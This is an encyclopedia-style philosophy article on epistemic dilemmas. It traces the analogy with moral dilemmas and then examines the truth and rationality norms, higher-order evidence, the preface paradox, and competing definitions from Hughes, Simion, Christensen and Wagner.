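# Epistemic dilemmas: can every available response to the evidence be wrong?

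## Moral dilemmas and the question they raise about belief

An epistemic dilemma is a situation in which every response a person could make to a question breaks some requirement on belief. It would be wrong to believe the claim at issue, to disbelieve it, or to leave the matter open. Philosophers disagree about whether such situations can arise and about which of the proposed cases would count. The idea is modelled on the moral dilemma, a situation in which whatever a person does breaks a moral requirement, and many current arguments about belief began as arguments about action.

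### Two moral cases

Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student whose brother was killed when Germany attacked in 1940. The student wanted revenge and thought the Germans' cause was evil, but to fight them he would have to join the Free French and leave his mother, who lived with him and had no other consolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes him as torn between devotion to one person, a morality of narrow scope but certain effect, and helping to defeat an aggressor, a morality of wide scope but uncertain effect.

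The other standard case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) opposes the idea that there are dilemmas, but still finds it plausible that part of what made the guard's act diabolical was that it put Sophie in one.

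In both cases, morality seems to require each of two actions, and the agent can do either one but not both. The same is true of conflicts that nobody finds tragic. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed and ought to protect people from harm, but the duty to prevent harm plainly overrides the other, and he can return the weapon when his friend recovers. A conflict is a genuine dilemma only if, in addition, neither requirement overrides the other.

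The Encyclopedia.com entry *Moral Dilemmas* describes how defenders of dilemmas test whether there is a real requirement on each side. They ask whether it would be wrong to pass over an option if there were no moral reason to choose the other. If there had been no war to join, the student would surely have been wrong to leave his mother. It is harder to show that neither requirement overrides the other. One may suspect that the student only lacks information, and that the duty to fight would prevail if he knew he would make a difference to the war, while the duty to his mother would prevail if he knew he would not. Sophie's case rules out that suspicion, because both demands come from the same precept, that she should save her child, and a precept cannot override itself.

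### Why moral philosophers disagree

Bernard Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) and a 1980 paper by Ruth Barcan Marcus did much to make dilemmas respectable. Both philosophers appeal to the guilt that seems fitting whichever way the agent acts. Williams also stressed that moral conflicts are contingent on how the world happens to be. To make room for them, he rejected agglomeration, the principle that if one ought to do A and ought to do B, then one ought to do both. Without agglomeration, the student ought to fight and ought to stay, but he has no duty to do both, which is impossible. Mathieu Beirlaen defends this picture of conflict in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, but thinks that Williams went too far in rejecting every application of the principle.

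Marcus responded to the charge that a moral code which yields dilemmas must be inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Keep your promises" and "help those in need" pass this test because we can imagine a world in which they never conflict. On her account, a dilemma arises from unfortunate circumstances, and the code itself may be sound. This answers the logical charge but gives little practical help. A defense attorney whose client has committed perjury must both keep the client's confidences and be candid with the court, and knowing that these duties never conflict in some other possible world doesn't help her decide what to do.

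Immanuel Kant, W. D. Ross and Earl Conee are among the opponents of moral dilemmas. Kant held that a duty expresses a kind of necessity and that two opposed actions cannot both be necessary, so the grounds of duty can conflict but duties themselves cannot. Ross held that particular circumstances can override any moral precept, which suggests that one of the conflicting precepts is always overridden. Many opponents also argue that a theory that demands incompatible actions fails to guide action, which is much of the purpose of a moral theory. Conee argued in 1982 that the principles that conflict with dilemmas, including agglomeration, are conceptual truths. He also thought that the appeal to guilt begs the question, because an agent who has done nothing wrong may fittingly feel regret, and insisting that she should feel guilt assumes that she did wrong.

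These opponents usually say that Sophie's real duty is disjunctive, meaning that she must save one child or the other. Similarly, a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong in leaving the second. Some defenders of dilemmas reply that the disjunctive answer works better when morality requires several actions than when it forbids every available action, and they think Sophie's case is of the second kind.

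Some people create their own moral dilemmas, for example by knowingly making two promises they cannot both keep. Others, like Sartre's student and Sophie, have dilemmas imposed on them by the world or by another person. Alan Donagan, an opponent of dilemmas, could accept the self-made kind, since it is no flaw in a moral theory that things go badly for people who have already violated it. Thomas Hill disagreed. He held that imperfect and often guilty people are morally required to act rightly from now on, so some right option must always be open to them.

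The distinction also applies to belief. Nick Hughes, a philosopher at Oslo and a leading proponent of epistemic dilemmas, has argued that a person who gathers evidence badly may be unable either to believe rationally on the basis of that evidence or, now that she has it, to suspend judgment rationally. If he is right, her situation is the epistemic counterpart of the two promises. It would be more disturbing if a careful and honest inquirer could also face a dilemma.

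### From action to belief

Williams thought that moral conflict differs from conflict between beliefs. When a person finds that two of her beliefs cannot both be true and decides in favor of one, she gives up the other, and nothing of it remains to trouble her. A desire or an obligation, however, can survive the decision to act against it. Because this contrast concerns beliefs that cannot both be true, it leaves open whether there are epistemic dilemmas, which would involve two requirements that a believer cannot both meet.

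A doxastic attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as belief or disbelief. Disbelieving a proposition amounts to believing its negation. Suspending judgment is also a doxastic attitude. A person suspends judgment when she has considered a question and settled on neither answer, which differs from never having thought about it. Many epistemologists also work with credences, which are degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who regards a coin as fair, for example, has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads.

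An epistemic requirement is a demand on these attitudes that comes from truth, knowledge, evidence or rationality. Moral and practical demands can also bear on belief, but they are not epistemic requirements. In *Epistemic Dilemmas: A Guide*, Hughes imagines a wealthy eccentric who offers him $100,000 to suspend judgment on whether a tree is growing out of his office floor. He can see that there is none, so his evidence favors disbelief, but self-interest favors suspending judgment. He still has an epistemically faultless option, which is to disbelieve and forgo the money, so the conflict is not an epistemic dilemma.

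Evidence also comes at two levels. Timothy Williamson opens *Epistemological Ambivalence* with a competent mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy. The proof is in fact valid, but she cannot quite follow their explanations. The steps of the proof are her first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether the theorem is true. Her colleagues' verdict is higher-order evidence, which concerns the quality of her evidence or reasoning. It gives her a reason to distrust her grasp of the proof but no argument that the theorem is false.

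With these terms the analogy is easy to state. Scott Stapleford and Kevin McCain, in *Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas*, put it in terms of duty: a person faces a genuine epistemic dilemma only if she has an epistemic duty to believe something and at the same time an epistemic duty not to believe it. (Writers on ethics sometimes speak of "epistemic conflicts" and mean something else, namely moral conflicts in which the agent does not know which duty prevails.)

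### Where the analogy strains

Nobody can decide to believe something the way Sartre's student can decide to enlist. Even if Hughes's eccentric doubled the offer, the person receiving it would still see a bare floor. This lack of control is a poor objection to epistemic dilemmas in particular, because it would count against nearly all epistemic requirements. The objection rests on the common view that people are obliged to do only what they can do, which might suggest that talk of duties to believe, and especially of conflicting ones, is confused. But people call a belief irrational when it goes against the evidence, without first asking whether the believer could drop it at will. Dilemmas are special because even full control would not help, since someone who could believe at will still could not both believe a thing and not believe it.

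Belief also offers a third option that action often lacks. If the student puts off his decision, he has in effect stayed at home, and if Sophie refuses to choose, both children will be killed. A person facing a hard question can suspend judgment, and often she should. A defender of epistemic dilemmas therefore has to show that suspending judgment would also break a requirement, not just that there are considerations for and against a claim. In some cases this takes a good deal of argument, but in others it looks easy. Someone who sees her mug in the dishwasher, in good light and with a clear head, would be oddly timid to suspend judgment about whether it is there.

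In *Dilemmic Epistemology*, Hughes (2017) describes a woman who believes that her mug is in the dishwasher, but a thief has replaced it overnight with a perfect replica. Hughes accepts a norm against believing falsehoods, which forbids her belief, and a norm in favor of believing rationally, which requires it. She cannot know that the norms conflict in her case, because if she learned of the theft, her belief would no longer be rational. Hughes concedes that the analogy with moral dilemmas is imperfect here, since people in moral dilemmas usually know it. He maintains that the difference does not matter, because one can be in a dilemma without knowing it.

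That seems right in some cases. A woman who has forgotten one of two incompatible promises is still obliged to keep both. But other cases count against it. Suppose someone secretly swaps a patient's medicine for poison, and a nurse administers it when all the evidence indicates that it is medicine. The outcome is terrible, but few would say the nurse faced a moral dilemma. Moreover, in some of the proposed epistemic dilemmas, the believer can see that each attitude open to her is faulty. Verena Wagner, in *Epistemic Dilemma and Epistemic Conflict* (2022), discusses incompatible intuitions about whether a dilemma must be apparent to the person in it and whether suspending judgment can resolve it. She traces them to philosophers' use of a single notion for both the state of the agent and the situation she is in.

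Hughes's guide connects these disputes to a larger division in epistemology. On one view, believers can always find out what epistemic norms require, use them as guidance and comply with them. On the other, believers may be unable to find out what the norms require or to comply with them. The two views agree about most ordinary cases, but the first rules out dilemmas and the second may allow them.

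### The debate since the 1980s

The epistemic discussion began with a puzzle about beliefs that undermine themselves. In 1987 Roy Sorensen examined people who have strong evidence for a claim that is true if and only if they do not believe it. Conee, already an opponent of moral dilemmas, worked on the same puzzle, as did Frederick Kroon. Douglas Odegard's *Resolving Epistemic Dilemmas* (1993) gave it a homely form: a runner has compelling evidence that she will win a race, but knows that if she believes it she will grow overconfident and lose. Conee's *Against an Epistemic Dilemma* followed in 1994 and recommended suspending judgment. (Hughes's guide dates both papers to 2006; the listing in PhilArchive's *Results for 'epistemic dilemmas'* has the right years.)

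David Christensen shifted the focus of the subject to higher-order evidence in his 2007 paper *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* He argued that a thinker who reasons flawlessly and then gets misleading evidence that her reasoning is faulty may be unable to satisfy every ideal of rationality at once. Others soon proposed more possible dilemmas. Jacob Ross found one in a probability puzzle in 2010, Tamar Gendler found one in the cognitive costs of stereotyping and of resisting stereotypes in 2011, and John Turri described expert testimony that seems to rule out suspending judgment in 2012.

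Few of these authors set out to defend dilemmas as a general feature of epistemic life. When John Gibbons considered that view in 2013, he called it "absurd" and "an abyss". In *Dilemmic Epistemology*, a direct reply, Hughes named the position dilemmism, pointed out that Gibbons had offered no argument against it, and proposed treating it as the leading candidate.

Three collections have appeared since. Routledge published McCain, Stapleford and Steup's *Epistemic Dilemmas* in 2022. Its fifteen chapters include Conee's "Epistemic Dilemmas Denied" and Christensen's "Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas". Routledge's second volume is Schmidt and Grajner's *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity* (2026). The book has twelve chapters and extends the topic to groups and to conditions of oppression. Oxford University Press published Hughes's *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas* on April 23, 2026. It contains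 seventeen papers, several of which had circulated as drafts for years.

Philosophers do not all mean the same thing by "epistemic dilemma". Christensen uses the term even where one of the conflicting norms takes priority, so that one response is less bad than the others. In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Mona Simion draws her conditions for a genuine dilemma from the moral literature and does not count such cases as dilemmas. In the broad sense, it is enough that every available response breaks an epistemic requirement. The strong sense also requires that no requirement take precedence over the rest, a condition that Plato's case of the borrowed weapon does not meet.

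## How a dilemma differs from conflicting evidence

Evidence often conflicts, and a careful person can usually respond to it without doing anything wrong. Suppose a cyclist and a bus driver disagree about whether a traffic light was red. Before hearing from them, an investigator has a credence of 0.5 that it was. Each witness is right about such things 80% of the time, whatever color the light is, and they have not spoken to each other.

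Their reports are easiest to combine using odds, meaning the credence that the light was red divided by the credence that it was not. The investigator starts with odds of 1. The cyclist would say the light was red with probability 0.8 if it was and 0.2 if it wasn't, so his report that it was red multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The bus driver's denial multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the odds return to 1 and the credence returns to 0.5.

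Now suppose the cyclist is right 90% of the time and the bus driver only 60%. The cyclist's report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the bus driver's by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds become 6 to 1, which is a credence of 6/7, or about 0.86.

In both versions the investigator has a permitted response. When the witnesses are equally reliable, she should keep her credence at 0.5 and suspend judgment. When the cyclist is more reliable, she should think it quite likely that the light was red. Philosophers disagree about whether 0.86 is enough for outright belief, but that is a question about which response is correct, and it gives no reason to think that none is. She may be unhappy to end up at 0.5, especially if she has a report to file, but she has broken no requirement. (Being noncommittal is not automatically safe, however. As Williamson points out, middling degrees of confidence can be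 unjustified too, and a credence of 0.5 would be a mistake when the cyclist is the better witness.)

### Rebutting and undercutting

A defeater is evidence that cancels the support other evidence gave. A rebutting defeater does this by outweighing the other evidence. In Mona Simion's *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, a four-year-old hears his mother coughing and tells her she has a cold, but her doctor says it is bronchitis. The child's opinion is some evidence, but the doctor's is much stronger, so the mother should believe the doctor and does nothing wrong by disregarding her son.

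An undercutting defeater shows that the original evidence was no guide to the matter. Suppose the investigator learns that the cyclist was facing the other way and guessed. Nobody has told her anything new about the light, but the cyclist's report now multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, or 1, which leaves them where they were. Only the bus driver's weak testimony remains, and her credence falls from 0.86 to 0.4. Simion's own example is a person who says when a train leaves and turns out to be a compulsive liar. (He has to be a liar whose statements bear no relation to the truth. If he always said the opposite of the truth, he would be an excellent source.)

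Defeat explains why general rules about belief can clash without producing dilemmas. Knoks, in *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, considers the rules that one ought to believe what one perceives and that one ought to believe outstanding testimony. These rules conflict when a wall looks red to someone but an excellent source has told them that it is white. One way to avoid calling this a dilemma is to add an "unless" clause to each rule, so that the rule does not apply in the troublesome circumstances. The other is to treat the rules as contributory, meaning that each gives a reason for a belief but does not settle by itself what to believe.

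### Building a definition in steps

Simion starts with the idea that a person is in a dilemma if she has only two options and each breaks a norm. This is too broad, since it covers Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, where one norm plainly outweighs the other. The definition also has to exclude cases of undercutting, where a consideration loses its force and so no longer requires anything. Simion calls a norm "active" if it still has force once everything relevant is taken into account. On her second definition, both options in a dilemma break active norms.

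She thinks even this is too broad, and gives the example of George, who breaks his promises whenever he can. George promises his colleague Anna to call her at a particular time on Thursday. On Thursday he looks at his watch and decides to take a nap first, expecting to be thirty or forty minutes late. But his watch is fast, and he calls at exactly the time he promised.

George has kept his promise, but he has not acted as a promise-keeper would. A promise-keeper would have called when the watch showed the agreed time, and because the watch was fast, that call would have come too early. So George could not both keep the promise and act as a promise-keeper would. Simion follows Williamson in calling "keep your promises" the primary norm here and "do what a promise-keeper would do" a norm derived from it. In her view both norms apply, since George would deserve blame for breaking either. But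 she thinks the primary norm takes precedence, so he does not face a dilemma. She supports this by pointing out that we describe him as lucky. If the norms had equal priority, she argues, we could not explain why we don't describe the outcome in neutral terms.

In her final definition, a genuine dilemma is a situation in which each of the two available options breaks a norm and neither norm takes precedence. One norm can take precedence by outweighing or undercutting the other, or because the other derives from it.

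### Does the last step define dilemmas away?

The argument from luck is weaker than it looks. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone was lucky too, and nobody concludes that the norm against driving drunk gave way. Now suppose the reverse case, in which a conscientious colleague with the same fast watch calls when it shows the agreed time, and so calls early. If the primary norm always took precedence, she ought to have taken a nap. Some philosophers would accept that, because they think what people ought to do depends on the facts and not on what they can tell about them. But that view is a substantial theory of obligation, and George's case doesn't establish it.

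Simion also says that George would deserve blame whichever norm he broke, to show that neither norm has lost its force. The difficulty is that if both norms keep their force, ranking the primary norm higher only determines which failure is worse, and George still fails whichever norm he breaks.

The last step matters because some of the main candidate dilemmas pair a norm with another that arguably derives from it. In the case of the woman whose mug a thief has replaced with a replica, the truth norm forbids her belief that her mug is in the dishwasher, and the rationality norm requires it. Many philosophers think that people ought to believe rationally because doing so is a way to reach the truth. If they are right, the rationality norm is derivative, and on Simion's definition the woman is not in a dilemma. The last step then rules out a dilemma by definition in cases like hers, even though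 nobody has found an attitude that she could take without breaking a norm.

Williamson uses the distinction between basic and derivative norms but reaches a different verdict. According to Hughes's summary, he argues that dilemmas can arise precisely when a basic norm conflicts with a derivative norm about one's evidence of complying with the basic one. The last step is reasonable if the aim is to reserve the word "dilemma" for cases like Sophie's, in which nothing favors either choice, but it doesn't show that the other conflicts are harmless.

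### What an epistemic Sophie's Choice would need

Because a believer can often suspend judgment, Simion requires one epistemic norm against believing a claim, an equally strong one against disbelieving it, and a third against suspending judgment. If the third is stronger than the other two, the believer has a dilemma between belief and disbelief. If all three are equally strong, she has a trilemma. Like the eccentric's $100,000, a villain's threat to shoot anyone who suspends judgment would not create an epistemic norm against suspending it.

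Simion offers a case of her own that might qualify as a dilemma. A listener knows that Mary and John are equally reliable. Mary says that the train leaves at a certain time, and John says that it doesn't. So far the listener should suspend judgment. But then Anna, who is at least as reliable, tells the listener that her evidence is not evenly balanced. In another version, Anna tells her that she is not permitted to suspend judgment.

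The version about unbalanced evidence is less troublesome than it seems, because Anna doesn't say which way the balance tips. Suppose the listener concludes that one of the other two is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, without knowing which is which. If Mary is the better witness, the listener's credence that the train leaves at that time should be 6/7, and if John is, it should be 1/7. Since she has no reason to favor either possibility, she averages the two credences and arrives at 0.5, which takes account of all three witnesses. Anna's claim that suspending judgment is not permitted is harder to accommodate, because someone with a credence of 0.5 can hardly do anything else. Simion is not convinced that either version works. She suggests that the right response may be to suspend judgment about what the evidence supports as well as about the train.

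### When there is a least bad option

In *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, Christensen (2021) uses "dilemma" in a broader sense. A person is in one if she will violate some rational principle whatever she believes, even if one of her responses might still be the most rational. This includes what the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called "resolvable dilemmas", in which one option is the least bad but still leaves something to answer for, a "remainder" or "residue".

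Christensen's main example is a pilot, Aisha, who correctly deduces a conclusion from two premises that she has excellent reason to believe. She then realizes that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen often impairs this kind of reasoning without people noticing. Christensen thinks it is more rational for her to lose confidence in the conclusion than to stay confident. But she would then be extremely confident of the premises and not of what follows from them, and there would still be something wrong with that combination.

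Christensen holds that Aisha breaks a rational requirement even if losing confidence is the most rational thing she can do. One could object that the most rational response is rationally perfect by definition, but he replies that this would hide what is interesting about the case. Respect for logical relations helps to explain why beliefs are rational in general, and whether the premises entail the conclusion does not depend on how much oxygen Aisha is getting. He adds that she may be entirely blameless, because calling a belief rational or irrational does not praise or blame the believer. Some moral philosophers set a stricter standard for a dilemma. According to *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, a need to apologize or to compensate someone does not establish a dilemma unless there are also grounds for blame or guilt.

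Aisha's case, as Christensen describes it, is therefore a dilemma in the broad (or weak) sense but not in the strong sense. Schmidt and Grajner's collection uses the weak definition.

Hughes regards the disagreement between Christensen and Simion as verbal, and observes that one author may describe a theory as accepting dilemmas while another describes the same theory as rejecting them. He doesn't stipulate a meaning for "dilemma" because he worries that a narrow one would hide what dilemmas have in common with closely related conflicts and a broad one would hide real differences. Instead, he places theories on a spectrum. At one end are theories on which apparent dilemmas are real, and at the other are those on which they are not dilemma-like at all. In the middle are the theories he calls "dilemmish", on which they have some features of a dilemma but not others. These include the intermediate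 views, on which there is a real conflict of norms but not a full dilemma.

Hughes is right about the word, because two philosophers who agree about which requirements Aisha breaks and which response is best can disagree only about vocabulary. But Christensen and Simion probably don't agree on both points. Simion treats evidence that one's reasoning is unreliable as an undercutting defeater, so the original support no longer demands belief to the extent that it is undercut. Christensen holds that the demand of logic remains in full. They therefore disagree about whether Aisha's best response is faultless, and no choice of terms would settle that. Arguments about which of two norms ranks higher are not verbal either, since they concern what people should believe.

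### Conflicting values instead of conflicting duties

So far, we have treated a dilemma as a clash of requirements. Ralph Wedgwood (2026), in *Dilemmas as Conflicts Between Values*, proposes a different account of both practical and epistemic dilemmas. As Hughes summarizes it, a dilemma is a case in which every available response is in some way worse than another available response. Wedgwood argues that this implies there are multiple values that rank the responses differently.

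If a person had three possible responses and only one value by which to rank them, at least one response would be no worse than any alternative. With two values, however, believing may be worse than suspending judgment by one value and better by the other.

The account seems to apply very widely. Even the investigator with two equally reliable witnesses gives up the chance of a true belief if she suspends judgment, and gives up her safety from error if she believes one of them. If gaining truth and avoiding error count as separate values, then conflicting evidence alone would satisfy the definition. Wedgwood therefore relies largely on further distinctions to pick out the troubling cases. He separates unreal dilemmas from real ones, and divides the real ones into resoluble and irresoluble. He finds the unreal and resoluble ones in a way untroubling, and thinks that only the irresoluble ones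 are undeniably troubling. The line between resoluble and irresoluble falls roughly where Simion draws hers between an ordinary conflict and a dilemma. But the two disagree substantively about what the conflict consists of, because a response can be worse in some way without being one that the person ought not to have given.

### Two forms of dilemma

Epistemic dilemmas can take two forms. In one, the norms both require and forbid the same response, as when the woman with the replica mug ought to believe rationally and ought not to believe falsely. In the other, the norms forbid every response without requiring any. Conee's 1994 description has this second form, since a person's epistemic reasons rule out believing a claim, denying it and withholding judgment on it. John Turri calls such a case an "impasse" and keeps the word "dilemma" for obligations to adopt incompatible options. Wagner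 treats the impasse as a special case of the dilemma, but this difference is only terminological.

Stapleford and McCain deny that people are ever required to hold a particular attitude. This rules out cases in which the norms both require and forbid a belief, but not cases in which the norms forbid everything. Cases of the second kind are harder to construct because, as Wagner points out, the norms must forbid every option open to the person, including forming no attitude at all. If suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, the norms must forbid four things: believing, disbelieving, suspending judgment and having no attitude.

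The two forms are also closer than they look. Suppose a person ought not to disbelieve a claim, ought not to suspend judgment on it and ought not to be without an attitude to it. By agglomeration, she ought to avoid all three. Believing the claim is the only way to do that, so it seems she ought to believe it. If she also ought not to believe it, the norms both require and forbid her belief. A philosopher who follows Williams in rejecting agglomeration can block this argument and keep the two forms distinct.

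### Feeling torn and being trapped

Feeling torn and being in a dilemma can each occur without the other. Wagner uses "epistemic dilemma" only for a situation in which the epistemic principles that apply to a body of evidence either recommend incompatible attitudes or forbid every option. She calls the state of mind "epistemic conflict". A person is in epistemic conflict about a question if she is strongly motivated to answer it, finds that she can't answer it on her present evidence, and doesn't expect her evidence to improve.

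Carl, a hospital worker with symptoms of COVID-19, is in epistemic conflict but not a dilemma. He took the last available test, and his sample was lost or contaminated. He badly wants to know whether he is infected, because he doesn't want to infect patients or stay home with a cold when the hospital needs him. The evidence is insufficient, so he should suspend judgment and take precautions. It takes him some effort to accept this, but he always had a faultless response available.

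Wagner contrasts Carl with Sarah, a student who has answered ten yes-or-no questions in an online test. The system tells her that exactly one answer is wrong, without saying which, and lets her revise her answers once. Sarah has equally strong evidence for each answer, so she has no basis for singling one out to reject. She can't believe that all ten are right, because she knows that one isn't. She could suspend judgment on each of them, but then she would disregard the good evidence that each is correct. Wagner concludes that Sarah is in a genuine dilemma. If she suspends judgment anyway, she stops struggling, but her response is still irrational. (The practical question is easy. If she changes an answer at random, she has nine chances in ten of lowering her score, so she should resubmit the test as it is.)

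Sarah's situation looks less desperate when described in terms of credences. She can have a credence of 0.9 in each answer and a credence of 0 that all ten are right. These credences are consistent and imply that she should expect nine correct answers, which matches the system's report. The difficulty returns only if she must also have outright beliefs and a credence of 0.9 makes it wrong to suspend judgment. Wagner's distinction doesn't depend on this case, though. The woman with the replica mug feels no conflict, so if she is in a dilemma, that is due entirely to her situation. To that extent, the dispute about whether a dilemma must be apparent to the person in it is about how to use the word "dilemma". Whether Sarah or the woman with the mug has a faultless response is a separate, substantive question.

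### Quasi-dilemmas and permissive cases

*Epistemic Dilemmas, Epistemic Quasi-Dilemmas, and Quasi-Epistemic Dilemmas* distinguishes dilemmas from two other kinds of situation that are easily confused with them. In an epistemic quasi-dilemma, a person's evidence points in different directions and does not determine a single justified attitude. Stapleford and McCain argue that there are no such cases, because every apparent one can in principle be resolved. They are more sympathetic to quasi-epistemic dilemmas, in which moral or practical obligations to do something relevant to knowledge make incompatible demands. For example, a doctor might have promised each of two families that she would spend the evening researching their child's illness, but have time for only one. She will break a promise whatever she does, but her obligations are moral, and she need not believe anything that she shouldn't.

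In a permissive case, the evidence allows more than one attitude. Two historians who have read the same documents might have credences of 0.6 and 0.7 that a letter is a forgery, and perhaps neither is making a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any permissive cases. Like a dilemma, a permissive case has no single attitude that the person ought to take, but it has several faultless attitudes rather than none.

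An opponent of dilemmas can try to treat them as ties between competing demands. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some moral conflicts are insoluble, but argues that the only obligation left in such a conflict is to satisfy one of the competing demands. On this view, an agent with two equally strong duties may choose either and does no wrong. The proposal works badly for a simple tie in the evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has equal evidence for heads and for tails, but she should suspend judgment about the next toss rather than believe whichever she likes. The proposal is more plausible when the tie is between two norms, such as a norm to follow the evidence and a norm to heed warnings about one's own reasoning. Aisha would then be permitted either to keep her confidence or to lose it. Christensen could not accept this, because he thinks that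 losing it is the better response but still a flawed one.

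## When the evidence supports a falsehood

The woman whose mug a thief has replaced with a replica does not have conflicting evidence. Everything she can see and remember indicates that her mug is in the dishwasher, and it isn't there. Hughes builds his main argument for dilemmism on her case:

1. People ought to believe only what is true.
2. People ought to believe what it is rational for them to believe.
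3. It is rational for the woman to believe that her mug is in the dishwasher, and irrational for her not to.
4. Her mug is not in the dishwasher.
5. So she ought to believe that it is there, and she also ought not to believe it.

The fourth claim is part of the story, and the third is hard to dispute. The woman remembers leaving the mug there and now sees an object with the same unusual pattern. She wants to drink tea from that mug, so she has a reason to settle the question. The argument therefore depends on the truth norm and the rationality norm.

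Hughes thinks the truth norm and the rationality norm are both binding because neither is optional. If the truth norm were optional, there would be nothing wrong with holding a belief one knows to be false, and if the rationality norm were optional, the same would go for a belief one knows to be irrational. One might object that the rationality norm explains what is wrong in both cases, since it is irrational to believe a known falsehood. Hughes replies that without the truth norm, it would be a mystery why this is irrational. His reply makes it plausible that truth matters to belief, but it doesn't show that every false belief breaks a requirement.

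Some philosophers defend the stronger knowledge norm, that people ought to believe only what they know. Nobody can know a falsehood, so anyone who accepts the knowledge norm must accept the truth norm too. The two norms differ over beliefs that are true by luck. If the thief had hidden the real mug at the back of the same dishwasher, the woman's belief would have been true, but she still wouldn't have known it. Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, argues from the knowledge norm, using the case of a gang that tries to steal a Brueghel painting from an Italian church but takes a replica that the police had put in its place. The thieves celebrate, and it would be irrational for them to doubt that they have a Brueghel.

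Hughes holds that neither norm takes precedence, so the woman's case is a dilemma in the strong sense. He thinks she isn't to blame for her false belief, because she has an excellent excuse. He also stresses that evidence usually isn't misleading, and that the norms agree when it isn't.

John Gibbons found this conclusion absurd and thought it far more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that the conclusion is true. People reasonably respond this way to arguments that nothing ever moves. But the response will do little to persuade anyone who finds the conclusion merely surprising.

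### A conflict the believer knows about

Unlike the woman, who cannot know that the norms conflict in her case, an author can know that they conflict somewhere in her book. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, and she has checked each so carefully that it is 99.9% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The book therefore has about a 63% chance of containing an error, although she can be almost certain of each claim individually. With 10,000 such claims, the chance of an error-free book would be about 0.005%.

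An author may not know that she has made an error, even if it is very probable that she has. In his guide, Hughes removes this doubt by having expert fact-checkers tell the author that exactly one of her claims is wrong, without telling her which. If there are 1,000 claims and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each is still 99.9% likely to be true, so the news gives her no reason to drop any particular belief. If it is still rational for her to believe each claim, she knows that she has a belief that the rationality norm requires and the truth norm forbids.

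This is a version of the preface paradox, in which an author apologizes in the preface for the errors that the book must contain. If the author writes there that the main text contains an error, the author's beliefs cannot all be true, because that statement would be false if the text had no errors.

The author could be sure of avoiding the error by suspending judgment on all 1,000 claims, but she would lose 999 true and well-researched beliefs. Hughes thinks we must count each belief as rational to avoid scepticism, and he has a point, since people are less than 99.9% certain of much of what they believe. As with Sarah's online test, however, the conflict disappears if we describe only the author's credences.

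The case shows that the norms can conflict even when the believer knows that they do. It doesn't show that the truth norm is a requirement. Someone who thinks of truth as a goal would say that the author has an excellent record, having missed it once in 1,000 attempts.

### Truth as an aim

Many philosophers say that belief aims at truth. A person can miss an aim without breaking a requirement, as when a basketball player takes a sensible shot and misses. If truth is only an aim, the woman ought to believe that her mug is in the dishwasher, and she is unlucky rather than in a dilemma.

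In favor of this view, the theft is not part of her evidence, so it is unclear in what epistemic sense she ought not to hold the belief. Hughes thinks this worry is partly about words. Some philosophers use "epistemically ought" to mean "ought, given the evidence", while he uses it for whatever concerns getting an accurate picture of the world. He can use the phrase this broadly, but doing so doesn't settle whether an inaccurate belief breaks a requirement.

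The woman also cannot use the truth norm to decide what to believe. Hughes argues in *Epistemology Without Guidance* that epistemologists should not choose between theories by how much guidance they give. He points out that the rationality norm can fail to guide people too. For example, someone who unconsciously and groundlessly thinks that a friend dislikes her may mistake an affectionate gesture for irritation and be in no position to know that her interpretation is irrational.

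In *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, Hughes takes rationality to consist in exercising dispositions that tend to produce knowledge. He also challenges anyone who sees nothing wrong with believing what one doesn't know to explain why rationality should be tied to such dispositions, and why anyone should be rational. A defender of the knowledge norm can answer that a norm about what people do usually comes with a norm to be the kind of person who complies with it.

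Mona Simion, Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen gave a different answer in 2016. They distinguished evaluative norms, such as "a good hospital is a clean hospital", from prescriptive norms, such as "drive under 70 miles an hour". In their view, a good belief is one that amounts to knowledge, but people are required to be rational, not to have only good beliefs. This requirement is meant to encourage the kind of thinking that leads to good beliefs.

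Hughes objects that whenever people can meet a standard for a good thing of some kind, they ought to meet it. A good knife is sharp, so a knife-maker ought to make his knives sharp. If a good belief is knowledge, a believer ought to believe only what she knows. Hughes also denies that prescriptive norms must serve to encourage good conduct. Telling a lobster that it is irrational would achieve nothing, but lobsters too need to think in ways that yield knowledge.

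The lobster is a problem for the idea that prescriptive norms must have a social function, but not for the simpler view that truth or knowledge is an aim. The principle about knives is doubtful where success is uncertain. A knife-maker can test the blade before he sells it, but a basketball player can be sure of never missing only if she never shoots, and nobody thinks she breaks a requirement with every miss. The woman with the mug is more like the player, since she could have been sure of avoiding error only by forming no belief. A requirement to be rational also doesn't have to rest on a further requirement. Drivers ought to wear seat belts because injuries are bad, but a driver who is hurt while wearing one has done nothing wrong. The truth norm therefore remains open to doubt.

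### Good dispositions and excuses

Other philosophers keep the truth norm or the knowledge norm and give rationality a lesser role. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that someone who suspended judgment about the mug would be open to criticism, because she would show a disposition that usually keeps people from gaining knowledge. But criticizing a person for a disposition is different from saying that she has broken a requirement. On this view, the woman ought not to believe that her mug is there.

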